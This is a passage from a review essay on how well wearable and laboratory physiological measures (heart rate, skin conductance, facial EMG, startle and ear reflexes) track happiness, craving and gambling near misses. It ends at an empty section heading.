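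These comparisons test one signal at a time, so a combination of signals might still distinguish emotions. To check, Siegel and colleagues trained a program to identify the emotion from all the signals together. Each case was one group's average bodily changes during one emotion, and the program chose among six answers, including neutral. It was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5 percent. Because 75 of the cases were anger, always answering "anger" would have been right 31.1 percent of the time. The trained program correctly identified 5 of the 39 happy cases and 4 of the 37 fearful ones.

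Sorting the emotions was difficult because most studies had recorded only a few signals, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values. But the program used group averages, which remove much of the noise found in one person's wristband readings. Siegel and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that used the same music and films. Each found a combination of signals that distinguished the emotions, but the two combinations didn't match.

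Happiness includes emotions as different as awe and amusement, and grouping them together could hide real patterns. In *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions*, Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues (2022) examined 11 positive emotions, including joy, pride, awe, contentment and craving, in 180 studies with 6,546 participants. They concluded that positive emotions produce either no increase in autonomic activity or a weak and highly variable one. This conclusion is more convincing because Kreibig had earlier argued for distinct patterns. It is still tentative, because the 686 effect sizes were divided among 11 emotions and several signals, and they describe their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. A weak response or none would be a particular problem for contentment, because a sensor could not tell contentment from ordinary rest.

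*Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions*, drawing on Kreibig's review, notes that autonomic responses follow whether an emotion is positive or negative more consistently than they follow specific emotions, and that negative emotions produce stronger responses than positive ones. But a difference in strength is of limited use to a sensor, because intense pleasure could produce the same reading as a mild fright.

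Levenson's reply to these results is that laboratory emotions are too weak. A photograph of a snake frightens most people less than a real snake does, so each emotion's distinct bodily pattern might appear only in real life. Siegel and colleagues checked whether more rigorous methods of producing emotion, or particular methods such as films or imagery, gave different results. Neither made a reliable difference for any emotion they could test, and no group of study features explained more than 5 percent of the variation. This only partly answers Levenson, because a rigorous method can still produce a weak emotion, and ethics committees would not let researchers stage something as frightening as a near crash.

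Terror and rage may therefore have clearer bodily patterns than laboratory studies can show. Such patterns would help little in measuring happiness, because most pleasant moments in ordinary life are mild. In the daily-life study cited above, small bodily changes were more common than large ones.

### What machine learning adds

Machine-learning models can find patterns in individual recordings that disappear in averages. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 16 model designs on 19 public datasets. All the datasets included skin conductance and photoplethysmography, the optical method that watches use to detect the pulse. Each model had to label stretches of data from people not in its training data as high or low in arousal and as pleasant or unpleasant.

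Singh and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For the label "unpleasant," for example, precision is the share of the program's "unpleasant" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of truly unpleasant moments that it finds. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The programs scored almost as well on valence as on arousal, which does not fit the simplest argument against arousal signals, that they reveal nothing about pleasantness. If that were true, the programs should have done far better on arousal. With both sensors, the best scores average 0.68 for arousal and 0.65 for valence across the 19 datasets, and the valence score is the higher of the two in nine of them. Programs trained on one sex and tested on the other also did better on valence, scoring about 0.70, compared with only 0.50 to 0.56 for arousal.

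But the programs gained little from combining the sensors. With skin conductance alone, the best valence scores average 0.66, slightly higher than with both sensors, and they are higher in 12 of the 19 datasets. So the programs were mostly not detecting a pattern across signals. It seems odd that skin conductance alone did this well on valence, because in the picture experiments it followed arousal more clearly than the other signals did. The scores for individual datasets may explain why.

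| Dataset | Who took part and what they did | Source of the valence label | Arousal F1 | Valence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 15 people reading, watching comedy, meditating and taking a stress test | Task | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ScientISST MOVE | 15 people lifting a chair, gesturing, jumping, walking and running | Task | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DAPPER | 88 people in daily life for five days | Own reports | 0.81 | 0.94 |
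| LAUREATE | 44 people at a university for 13 weeks | Own reports | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| VERBIO | 49 people speaking in public | Own reports | 0.72 | 0.34 |

In WESAD, the unpleasant task was the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. The label came from the task, so even a participant who enjoyed the speech was labelled as having an unpleasant experience. Talking changes breathing and heart rate, and arithmetic produces bodily changes of its own. A program could therefore score well by detecting that someone was talking and calculating, but it might then classify a lively dinner with friends as distress.

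The ScientISST MOVE result makes this explanation more plausible. Its participants mostly performed ordinary movements, so the best program, which scored 0.82 for valence, had probably learned to tell the movements apart.

The speakers in VERBIO were all doing much the same thing, so a program could not use the activity as a clue to how each one felt. The best score was 0.34 with both sensors and 0.40 with skin conductance alone. These datasets differ in more than their labeling, but across the whole collection, the valence score averages 0.69 in the eight datasets that took their labels from the task and 0.58 in the ten that used people's own reports.

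A program that detects only arousal can also seem to detect valence if the dataset lacks some combinations of the two. In six of the 19 datasets, at least one of the four combinations of high or low arousal with pleasant or unpleasant feeling never occurred. If nobody was ever both excited and happy, for example, a program could label every aroused moment "unpleasant" and be right every time.

DAPPER is the hardest result to dismiss, because its participants reported their own feelings in daily life and the best program still reached an F1 score of 0.94. The wristband may have detected a real difference between pleasant and unpleasant moments, or most of the reported moments may have been pleasant. If 89 percent were pleasant, a program that labeled every moment "pleasant" would also reach an F1 of 0.94 for that label, so the score alone can't settle which explanation is right.

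Choosing the best of 16 models also inflates the results, as the search for the best model did in the pupil study. If all 16 models were no better than chance, and their scores varied independently around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would score about 0.59. This can't explain the 0.98 for WESAD, but it matters for the many datasets with scores near 0.6.

Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026), in *From Stress to Affect*, report much better results from adding chest sensors and more signals, including breathing, skin temperature and movement. On WESAD, their best program distinguished stress, amusement and a neutral state with 99 percent accuracy, although the doubts about that dataset's labels apply here too. Their result on EmoWear, a dataset in which 48 people watched video clips and rated their own feelings, is stronger evidence. The best program there classified valence correctly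 about 90 percent of the time. Every program did better with wrist and chest sensors together than with either alone, which supports the idea that several signals are better than one.

The EmoWear result is less conclusive than it looks, for two reasons. The movement sensors could pick up laughing or flinching, which are behavior rather than autonomic arousal. Hagos and colleagues also tested each program on a new person but did not hold back any clips, so the programs may have learned to recognize the clips. The pupil study by Lee and colleagues has the same weakness.

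A small experiment without those extra sensors gave much poorer results. In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, Site, Lohiranta and Lipping (2026) showed nine film clips to 22 people while recording their heart activity and skin conductance. From these signals, the best programs reached 53 percent accuracy in sorting moments into four groups of emotions and 54 percent in classifying arousal. Even these figures may be too high, because everyone saw the clips in the same order and skin conductance tends to drift over a session. When Site and colleagues also gave the programs people's own ratings of valence and arousal, accuracy for the four groups rose to about 86 percent. The improvement is unsurprising because the groups come from Russell's map of valence and arousal, but it shows how much the sensors failed to capture.

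### How much a weak signal tells

A signal can carry real information about valence and still be nearly useless for judging a single moment. Suppose that 40 percent of a woman's emotional moments are unpleasant, and that her wristband sounds an alarm in 50 percent of the unpleasant moments and 40 percent of the pleasant ones. (These numbers are invented.) Of 1,000 emotional moments, 400 are unpleasant and set off 200 alarms, while 600 are pleasant and set off 240. Most of the alarms therefore sound when she is feeling good. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that she feels bad when she hears one:

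P(unpleasant, given an alarm) = (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.20 / 0.44 ≈ 0.45

She learns little whether or not the alarm sounds. An alarm raises the chance from 40 percent to about 45 percent, and silence lowers it to about 36 percent.

The program that Siegel and colleagues trained was no more informative than this. It chose one of the four unpleasant emotions for 137 of the 173 unpleasant cases (79 percent), but also for 26 of the 39 happy ones (67 percent). If the woman's wristband performed like that, an alarm would raise the chance from 40 to 44 percent.

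Several weak alarms can add up to a strong one if each adds separate information. Here, an alarm sounds 1.25 times as often in unpleasant moments as in pleasant ones (50/40), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an unpleasant moment by 1.25. Three such alarms sounding together would raise the chance from 40 to 57 percent, and it would take 12 to reach 90 percent. Heart rate and skin conductance are not independent, because both tend to rise with arousal, so the second alarm largely repeats the first. Adding a signal that varies with valence would help far more than adding another measure of arousal.

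## Measures that do follow valence: facial muscles and the startle reflex

The activity of two facial muscles followed valence in *Looking at pictures*. Two reflexes also change with valence: the blink that follows a sudden noise, and a tiny twitch of the muscle behind the ear. These measures are better than heart rate or skin conductance at distinguishing reactions to a picture of a skier from reactions to a picture of a mutilated body, but people also frown, smile and blink for reasons unrelated to pleasure.

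### Frowning and smiling muscles

Facial electromyography (facial EMG) records the electrical activity of facial muscles through small electrodes on the skin. Most studies of emotion record from two muscles. The corrugator supercilii draws the eyebrows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus major pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile.

Electrodes can detect contractions that are too weak to see. *Using facial EMG to track emotion during language comprehension* (Van Berkum, Struiksma and 't Hart, 2020) describes an early experiment in which people imagined happy, sad and angry situations. The frown muscle became more active when the situation was sad or angry and less active when it was happy, but the researchers could not readily see these changes on videotapes of the participants' faces. In 1986 the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues showed 28 people pictures of mildly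 or moderately pleasant or unpleasant scenes. Muscle activity over the brow, eye and cheek differed with both the pleasantness and the intensity of the reactions, but the videotapes again showed no obvious expressions.

The frown muscle is more informative than the smile muscle. Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003), in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity*, presented 68 women with pictures, sounds and words, and asked how positive and how negative each one made them feel. Frown-muscle activity rose in almost a straight line from the most pleasant items to the most unpleasant. The muscle also relaxed as people felt better, so it could register pleasure as well as displeasure. The smile muscle did not respond reliably to words. For pictures and sounds, its activity followed a U shape, high for pleasant items but also rising for very unpleasant ones, so a strong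 reading could come from either end of the scale.

In other experiments, too, emotion affected the frown muscle more consistently than the smile muscle. Van Berkum and colleagues list 37 experiments on emotional language that recorded both muscles. Twenty found effects of emotion in both, 12 only in the frown muscle, three only in the smile muscle and two in neither. *Bodily Reactions to Emotional Words Referring to Own versus Other People's Emotions* reports that when 29 people read emotional words, valence accounted for 31 percent of the variation in their average frown-muscle activity and 13 percent in their smile-muscle activity, after the analysis set aside stable differences between people.

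However, averaging over many words makes both muscles look like better measures of valence than they are. *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition* reports that as people watched moving faces, the valence they felt had a correlation of −0.26 with frown-muscle activity and 0.28 with smile-muscle activity. Each muscle therefore accounted for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in felt valence. Some of the correlation may reflect copying, because people tend to imitate the expressions they see. The correlations with felt arousal were much weaker, at −0.07 and 0.07, whereas one would expect skin conductance to correlate more strongly with arousal than with valence.

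An experiment with sentences separated valence from arousal more directly. Van Berkum and colleagues reported that very unpleasant verbs produced more frown-muscle activity than neutral ones within 600 milliseconds. Because the unpleasant verbs were also more arousing, the researchers compared calm and arousing verbs that were equally pleasant, and found no difference in frown-muscle activity. Valence and arousal are harder to separate with music. In *Locus of emotion influences psychophysiological reactions to music*, frown-muscle activity rose as the music became more unpleasant, but it also fell as the music became more energetic, and both effects were small.

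### The startle reflex

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and the strength of the blink depends partly on how they already feel, an effect called startle modulation. To measure it, researchers place an electrode below the lower eyelid, over the ring of muscle that closes the eye (the orbicularis oculi). They show the person a picture and, while it is still on the screen, play an unexpected 50-millisecond burst of white noise. The electrode records how strongly the muscle contracts. They repeat this with many pictures and compare the same person's blinks during pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones.

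Scott Vrana, Ellen Spence and Peter Lang reported in 1988 that people blinked hardest while looking at unpleasant pictures and most weakly while looking at pleasant ones, with neutral pictures in between. Penn State's textbook chapter lists mutilations, snakes and spiders as examples of the unpleasant pictures, and food, children and erotica as examples of the pleasant ones. Lissek (2004) notes that the difference also appears when the two kinds of picture are equally arousing. A thrilling picture and a horrifying one that produce the same skin conductance response can therefore produce blinks of different strength.

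Lang and his colleagues explained this result in *A Motivational Analysis of Emotion* (1992) by proposing that emotions draw on two brain systems, an appetitive one for approaching things such as food and an aversive one for defense against threats. Each system, when active, strengthens its own reflexes and weakens the other's. A blink protects the eye, so it is a defensive reflex. A picture of a snake activates the aversive system, which primes the blink before the noise arrives, whereas a picture of a feast activates the appetitive system, which weakens the blink. Imagining pleasant or unpleasant events has the same effects as seeing them.

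Penn State's chapter describes the blink as a measure of valence in high-arousal situations. When pictures are only moderately arousing, the pattern can shrink or even reverse. Startle modulation therefore works best in the upper half of Russell's map, where it can help separate excitement from distress. It is much less useful for telling whether someone who is resting is contented or gloomy.

Even with arousing pictures, a weak blink does not always mean pleasure. In *Effect of Emotional Picture Viewing on Voluntary Eyeblinks*, Finnish participants blinked hardest during unpleasant pictures, as expected, but least during neutral ones. The researchers suggest that Finns may have found the pleasant pictures less pleasant than Americans do. Close attention can also change the pattern. An abstract in *Sample records for eyeblink startle reflex* describes an experiment in which people read emotional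 adjectives. Those who processed the words superficially showed the usual result, but those who thought about their meaning blinked harder during pleasant words than during unpleasant or neutral ones. The proposed explanation is that the noise interrupts deep processing. If so, someone absorbed in a good novel might blink as hard as someone in distress.

The loud noises used to trigger the startle reflex would also spoil most people's enjoyment of what they were doing, which changes the feeling being measured. Blinks weaken, too, as the noise becomes familiar. Lissek tested puffs of air as a less unpleasant alternative, but these would still be an interruption. Startle modulation is therefore a laboratory method for comparing groups of pictures or people, and is poorly suited to measuring happiness with a wearable device.

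### The reflex behind the ear

The postauricular reflex becomes stronger in pleasant states, while the startle blink weakens. The reflex is a twitch, triggered by a short noise, in a muscle that once pulled our ancestors' ears up and back. Researchers first reported in 2004 that the twitch is larger when people look at pleasant pictures than at neutral or unpleasant ones. One explanation is that baby mammals with movable ears fold them back while nursing, so the muscle may have become linked to food and closeness.

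Hasenack, Keizer and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of the post-auricular reflex in response to social and CT-optimal touch*, tested which pleasures strengthen the reflex. In one part of the experiment, 43 people looked at pictures while hearing clicks. The reflex was about 21 percent larger for pleasant pictures than for unpleasant ones, but almost all of the increase came from food and erotica. The reflex was no larger for adventure pictures and nurturing scenes than for neutral pictures. It was also no larger when messages told participants they had won money than when messages told them they had lost it.

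In the main part of the experiment, a researcher or a robot stroked the participants' forearms, either slowly or quickly. People rated slow strokes as more pleasant than quick ones, by 573 to 551 on a scale that ran to 1,000, but the size of the reflex did not differ. The reflex was about 12 percent larger for human touch than for the robot's, and people also liked human touch more. Yet the ratings did not predict the size of the reflex. The difference in pleasantness between slow and quick strokes may have been too small to show up in the reflex. Still, the reflex would not work as a measure of enjoyment in general, because it would miss the pleasure of a mountain view or a winning lottery ticket.

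The signal is also weak. Of the 56 participants, nine had no usable reflex in either ear, and another 12 had a usable one in only one ear.

### Do these measures follow liking or wanting?

A measure of valence could still fail to distinguish enjoying a reward from looking forward to it. Hasenack and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Hebert and colleagues in which the postauricular reflex grew while people looked at pictures of food, but not while they waited for the pictures to appear. Hebert's team took this as a sign that the reflex follows liking more than wanting. But nobody ate anything, and pictures of food can also make people want to eat, so the experiment does not separate liking from wanting very well.

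Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, used real rewards and drugs. In animals, dopamine contributes to wanting, while stimulating opioid receptors in certain small brain areas increases facial signs of liking. The researchers therefore gave amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, to 42 volunteers; naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, to 44; and a placebo to 45. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received what.

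At the start of each trial, a screen showed whether the reward would be chocolate milk or a gentle caress of the forearm. The volunteers rated how much they wanted it, then squeezed a handgrip. Squeezing harder improved their chance of getting the reward, and if they missed it they received a version they liked less. They then rated how much they had liked what they got. Electrodes over the frown and smile muscles recorded muscle activity throughout. If smiling when receiving a reward tracks liking, naltrexone should weaken it and amisulpride should not.

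| Measure | Placebo | Amisulpride (blocks dopamine) | Naltrexone (blocks opioids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing force for food, as a percentage of maximum | 80 | 75 | 74 |
| Frown-muscle activity when food was announced (placebo = 100) | 100 | 108 | 109 |
| Change in smile-muscle activity as liking rose, on receipt of the reward | +5.7 | +0.6 | −7.9 |

Before any reward arrived, the frown muscle relaxed more when people wanted the reward more and squeezed harder to get it, and the smile muscle became more active when they wanted the milk more. Both drugs reduced how hard people worked for food and increased frowning when food was announced on the screen. A relaxed brow and a slight smile can therefore show that a person wants something before they have had a chance to enjoy it.

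Once the reward arrived, people who had taken the placebo smiled more for the rewards they liked more, while those on naltrexone smiled less for them. Korb and colleagues conclude that only blocking opioid receptors altered facial reactions during enjoyment. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The difference between the drug groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.09), although a second, Bayesian analysis supported the contrast between naltrexone and placebo. The link between liking and smiling also nearly vanished in the amisulpride group. That group did not differ reliably from either of the others, so the experiment can't show that blocking dopamine left the link intact.

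Neither drug changed what people reported about wanting or liking. Naltrexone may have reduced their pleasure without their noticing or reporting it, in which case the smile muscle tracked pleasure better than their reports did. Or it may have changed how they smiled without changing their pleasure, in which case the muscle was misleading. Neither this experiment nor later work has settled which explanation is right. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, morphine, which activates opioid receptors, had no detectable effect on either muscle. Smile-muscle activity did rise with wanting when people learned which reward they were about to get. *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* (2021) cites at least three studies, including that of Korb and colleagues, in which people enjoyed caresses as much or more after a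 drug had blocked their opioid receptors.

For now, timing is the most practical way to separate wanting from liking with facial EMG. A smile while chocolate milk is in someone's mouth is better evidence of liking than a smile when they are told it is coming. Distinguishing the two requires a record of when the milk arrived.

### When faces mislead

A polite smile at a dull joke contracts the same smile muscle as a smile of amusement. Researchers usually tell them apart by the orbicularis oculi, the muscle around the eye. A standard smile uses the muscles around the mouth, while a "genuine," or Duchenne, smile also uses the eye muscle (Kraft and Pressman, 2012). Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) considered its contraction the best-documented sign of a smile of enjoyment, because it had appeared more often in situations designed to produce positive emotions than in those designed to produce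 negative ones.

But the eye muscle also contracts for other reasons. In an experiment that van Berkum and colleagues describe, people heard the name "Sarah" in an angry, neutral or mildly positive voice. The eye muscle was more active for both the positive and the angry voice than for the neutral one. Wincing also tightens the eyes, so someone who bangs an elbow and laughs may contract both the smile muscle and the eye muscle. Sensors over those two muscles could then record the same pattern as a smile of enjoyment. Adding a sensor over the frown muscle would help if the person also lowered their brows, as people in pain often do.

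People also frown when they concentrate, so activity in the frown muscle doesn't always indicate negative feeling. Van Berkum and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read groups of three words. Some groups had a common theme, such as "salt," "deep" and "foam," which all suggest the sea. Others had none, such as "dream," "ball" and "book." People frowned more and smiled less at the unrelated words. This may reflect mild annoyance, but it may also reflect the effort of searching for a connection. By this measure, someone enjoying a difficult crossword could appear less happy than someone doing nothing.

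Some people's faces move very little, whatever they feel. *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease* reports that people with Parkinson's disease had weaker responses in both muscles than healthy people. A scale based on healthy people's responses would underestimate the patients' pleasure and distress. In the same experiment, the smile muscle responded more to exciting pleasant pictures than to calm ones, so its response may also understate quiet enjoyment.

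Davis (2009) mentions a woman whose face was completely paralyzed but whose emotional responses were typical, so a still face does not imply an absence of feeling. Davis also asked some of 142 people to hold back their expressions while they watched positive and negative video clips. This weakened some of their emotions, which suggests that expression may influence feeling to some extent.

### Sensors on the face, and how to fool them

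Laboratory facial EMG requires someone to clean the skin and attach electrodes, but a wearable device can hold sensors against several facial muscles at once. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* (2022) tested such a device on 38 people who watched 25 videos. The frown muscle again became steadily less active as people felt better. The smile and eye muscles were more active during videos people rated as more pleasant, but they also became more active as feelings moved from neutral toward unpleasant, forming a V-shaped pattern. *The Research*, an online collection of facial EMG studies, adds that highly arousing videos increased activity in every muscle except the frown muscle. The smile and eye sensors therefore responded partly to arousal, as a heart-rate monitor does.

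If a company that sells headsets trained its software to choose the videos that produce the highest smile-muscle reading, comedies would raise the score, but so might revolting videos that make people grimace. The software could also raise it by getting people to talk or eat, since both use the muscles around the mouth, or by putting them in a video call with someone they felt they had to be polite to.

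An even easier way to raise the smile reading is to put a pencil in the user's mouth. Kraft and Pressman describe a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and his colleagues, in which people who held a pencil in a way that activated their smile muscles rated cartoons as funnier. In 2016, however, 17 laboratories jointly repeated the experiment and found no such effect. The pencil would raise the reading whether or not it made anything more enjoyable.

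Rewarding the software for a relaxed frown muscle would remove the incentive to make people grimace, but it would create others. The software could play energetic music or avoid documentaries that make people think. A user could improve the score with Botox, which cosmetic doctors inject into the frown muscle to paralyze it. Davis (2010) describes a study in which nine of ten patients with depression were no longer clinically depressed two months after such injections. That study had no control group, and the patients knew what the researchers hoped to find. Even if the injections improved people's moods, the reading would stay low on bad days because the muscle could no longer contract properly.

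In an experiment by Hasenack and colleagues, pictures of food and erotica strengthened the postauricular reflex, but pictures of adventure and nurturing scenes did not. Software that optimized for this reflex would therefore favor a narrow range of pleasant content, showing food and erotica rather than scenes such as a family reunion.

A score that required a smile, tightened eye muscles and a relaxed brow at the same time would be harder to raise with a grimace or a pencil. But the brow relaxed and the smile muscle became more active when Korb and colleagues merely announced chocolate milk that people wanted. Software could therefore raise such a score by announcing treats more often than it delivered them, at least until users stopped believing the announcements.

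## Craving and near misses: strong arousal without enjoyment

The volunteers who relaxed their brows at the promise of chocolate milk may have enjoyed wanting it, but the woman who smelled smoke outside a bar may have felt a strong craving without enjoying it. A slot machine that stops one symbol short of a jackpot can annoy a player and still make him want another spin. If heart rate or sweating rises at such moments, an arousal sensor will score them as it would pleasures.

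### What craving is

*The Craving-Manager smartphone app designed to diagnose substance use/addictive disorders* defines craving as an unwanted, persistent and intense desire to use a substance or engage in a behavior. Craving is an extreme form of wanting, so people can crave a drug that they no longer enjoy much. It differs from withdrawal, which consists of symptoms such as irritability and poor sleep that follow when a drug wears off. It also differs from habit, since someone may light a cigarette with coffee every morning without any particular desire for it.

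*Cue reactivity* is a person's subjective and physical response to reminders of a drug or other reward. *Genes, Cognition, and Their Interplay in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* attributes it to Pavlovian conditioning. After someone has smoked in the same bar many times, the bar can bring on craving, a faster pulse or sweating.

Researchers usually measure cue reactivity by comparing responses to two cues. They might hand a smoker a lit cigarette and, at another point in the session, a pencil. Each time, they record heart rate, sweating and skin temperature, and ask how strongly the person wants to smoke. They need the neutral cue because picking up and paying attention to any object can change the readings.

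*The CB1R rs2023239 receptor gene variant significantly affects the reinforcing effects* reports an experiment of this kind with about 100 regular smokers. Smoking cues made them crave cigarettes more than neutral cues did, lowered their good mood and raised their bad mood. Their hearts also slowed more for the smoking cues. The effects on mood were modest, and the drop in good mood only just reached statistical significance, but craving and enjoyment clearly did not rise together.

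### How strongly the body responds to drug cues

*Meta-analysis of cue-reactivity in addiction research* (Carter and Tiffany, 1999) pooled 41 such experiments with alcoholics, smokers, and people addicted to cocaine or heroin. *A Meta-Analysis of Cue Reactivity in Tobacco Cigarette Smokers* (Betts, Dowd and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from 128 publications on smokers alone. The table gives the average differences between responses to drug cues and neutral cues, in standard deviations. Some of the figures for smokers come from *Cue-reactivity targeted smoking cessation intervention in individuals with tobacco use disorder*, a review that summarizes both analyses.

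| Measure | All drugs, 1999 | Smokers, 1999 | Smokers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated craving | 0.92 | at least 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Sweating | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Heart rate | 0.26 | 0.21 | not significant |

Drug cues changed people's rated craving far more than their sweating or heart rate. If single readings followed bell curves separated by the 1999 effect sizes for all drugs, the best cutoff would correctly sort drug cues from neutral ones 68 percent of the time using rated craving, 58 percent using sweating and 55 percent using heart rate. For smokers, the bodily effects were even smaller in the newer, larger analysis.

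These averages do not fit well with the idea that craving makes the heart pound. A person can report an overwhelming desire while their pulse hardly changes. The heart rate and skin conductance averages also resemble those that Siegel and colleagues found for happiness (0.33 for heart rate and 0.50 for brief skin conductance responses). The comparison is rough, because they measured change from rest and the cue studies measured change from a neutral cue. Still, a small rise in both signals on a wristband would give little basis for telling whether the wearer was happy or had just noticed an open bottle.

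The arousal response depends on the type of cue. According to the review *Virtual reality*, smokers' heart rates rose when a character in a simulated scene lit a cigarette or offered them one, but not when they saw a pack on a table. *Virtual Reality (VR) in Assessment and Treatment of Addictive Disorders* reports that in simulated scenes of cocaine use, heart rate rose along with craving, but skin conductance did not change. For cannabis cues, *Craving cannabis* reports a trivial average effect on heart rate of 0.14, which is so uncertain that the cues could actually lower heart rate.

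Betts and colleagues also found no reliable relation between abstinence and the size of the cue-induced craving effect. This helps to separate craving from withdrawal, because if cue-induced craving were only withdrawal, smokers who had gone without cigarettes should have shown more of it.

### Is craving pleasant?

In the pooled smoking studies, neither the startle reflex nor recordings of facial and other muscles differed significantly between smoking cues and neutral ones. Drug cues should strengthen people's startle blinks and make them frown more if craving were reliably unpleasant, and do the opposite if it were reliably pleasant.

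That result has at least two possible explanations. The recordings may have been too few or too noisy to show a real effect, or craving may be pleasant for some people and unpleasant for others, so that their responses cancel out when researchers average them. Evidence about alcohol favors the second explanation. According to *Virtual reality*, cues such as the sight of a drink make patients with alcohol use disorder more anxious but make social drinkers less anxious, and this difference in anxiety distinguishes the two groups better than the strength of their craving does.

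People who react more strongly to drug cues are more likely to use the drug later or to relapse. How much craving people report when they encounter a cue predicts this better than their bodily reactions do, though bodily reactions predict it too. A strong response to a cue may therefore be a useful warning for a doctor, but a happiness measure that treated arousal as enjoyment would record it as an increase in happiness.

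### Could a wristband detect craving?

Craving rises and falls within hours, so a weekly appointment will miss most of it. A wristband that noticed it as it happened could prompt someone to call a friend or leave the bar. The laboratory figures show how hard this would be. Suppose that a man craves alcohol during 50 of every 1,000 readings, and that craving raises his sweating by 0.40 standard deviations, the 1999 average. (The 50 is invented.) If the alarm is sensitive enough to catch half of the craving readings, it will also sound in about 34 percent of the others:

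true alarms = 50 × 0.50 = 25

false alarms = 950 × 0.345 ≈ 328

Only about 7 percent of the alarms would then come during craving, compared with 5 percent if he picked moments at random. Adding heart rate, movement and location would raise that percentage, and so would learning one person's habits. But studies disagree on whether these signals change with craving. *A Scoping Review on Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* describes two studies in which heart-rate variability changed with craving, one in which neither heart-rate variability nor skin conductance did, and another in which neither heart rate nor skin conductance did. Skin conductance responses to smoking cues also shrink as people see the cues repeatedly. A question on the man's phone would interrupt him more, but it would measure craving directly.

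### Near misses

Gambling can produce craving without any drug. *Cue-reactivity in behavioral addictions* pooled 18 studies and found that people with gambling, gaming or buying disorders had stronger felt responses to relevant cues than other people did, by 0.84 standard deviations. Gambling also lets researchers test wanting and liking more precisely, because they can change what a player sees while keeping the payout the same.

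A near miss is a losing gamble that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. For *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues built a simple slot machine with two reels of six symbols, and 40 students each played 60 rounds. In each round, either the student or the computer picked a symbol on the left reel, and the right reel then spun and slowed to a stop. If the chosen symbol stopped on the central line, the student won 50 pence. If it stopped one place away, the round was a near miss, and if it stopped further away, it was a full miss. After each round, the students rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue.

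When the students had picked the symbol themselves, they rated near misses as less pleasant than full misses but had a stronger desire to keep playing after them. Most of this increase in desire came from rounds in which the symbol passed through the winning line and stopped just beyond it. When the computer had picked the symbol, near misses reduced the desire to play.

Clark and colleagues attribute the importance of choice to an illusion of control. A basketball shot that hits the rim shows that the player is improving, so it makes sense to try again. A slot machine picks each result at random, so a near miss doesn't show improvement, but players who have chosen their own symbol may respond as if it did. This response may be partly learned. *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* describes an experiment in which gamblers who learned to associate near misses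 with losing paid less attention to them than gamblers who learned to associate them with "almost."

In a second group of 15 people, brain scans showed more activity after near misses than after full misses in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, two regions that also responded to wins. Nobody in the scanner rated how pleased they were, but the first group's ratings suggest that players don't enjoy near misses, despite this overlap with wins. People whose insula responded more to near misses also reported a larger increase in their desire to play, which is at least as consistent with wanting as with liking.

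#### What the body does after a near miss

The largest test of bodily responses is a Swedish study, *Autonomic responses during Gambling* (Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues, 2022), in which 270 young adults played a more realistic version of Clark's game. Every player picked their own symbols, paid 15 kronor for each losing spin and gained 100 for each win. The ratings below are on a ten-point scale. The heart-rate column shows how far the pulse rose from its low point just after the result, and skin conductance is on a logarithmic scale.

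| Outcome | Pleased with result | Want to continue | Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | Skin conductance response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 8.2 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 0.60 |
| Near miss, stopped before the line | 1.6 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 0.37 |
| Near miss, stopped past the line | 1.6 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 0.36 |
| Full miss | 1.6 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 0.32 |

Heart rate rose most after near misses, which players enjoyed about as little as any other loss. The rise did not track wanting either, as it was largest after the near misses that left players least eager to continue. It may reflect frustration. The differences in heart rate were only about one beat per minute, and recordings from 264 people were needed to establish them. Still, tuning this game for the largest rise in heart rate would produce more near misses and fewer wins.

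Skin conductance tracked enjoyment better, since the largest responses followed the wins that people enjoyed. Most earlier experiments found the same order, with the largest responses after wins, smaller ones after near misses and the smallest after full misses. Hultman and colleagues cite an exception by the psychologist Mike Dixon's group, in which near misses produced larger skin responses than wins. Dixon's group described near misses as frustrating. Players usually pause after a win before they spin again, but the group found no such pause after near misses, which suggests that players were not savoring them.

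A drug experiment gives another reason not to treat the skin response to a win as a measure of pleasure. In *Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies*, male recreational gamblers played a slot machine after taking the opioid blocker naltrexone or a placebo. If opioid-driven pleasure caused the skin responses, naltrexone should have reduced them. Instead, it increased the difference in skin response between wins and full misses. The study was preliminary and its groups were small.

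Heart rate and skin conductance can follow a different pattern in other games. *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* reports that in the 30 seconds before players of the puzzle game Candy Crush narrowly failed a level, their heart rates were higher than before an ordinary loss and about the same as before a win. Heart rate alone would therefore not have distinguished a narrow failure from a win. Skin conductance rose before wins but changed little before losses of either kind.

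#### Which findings have held up

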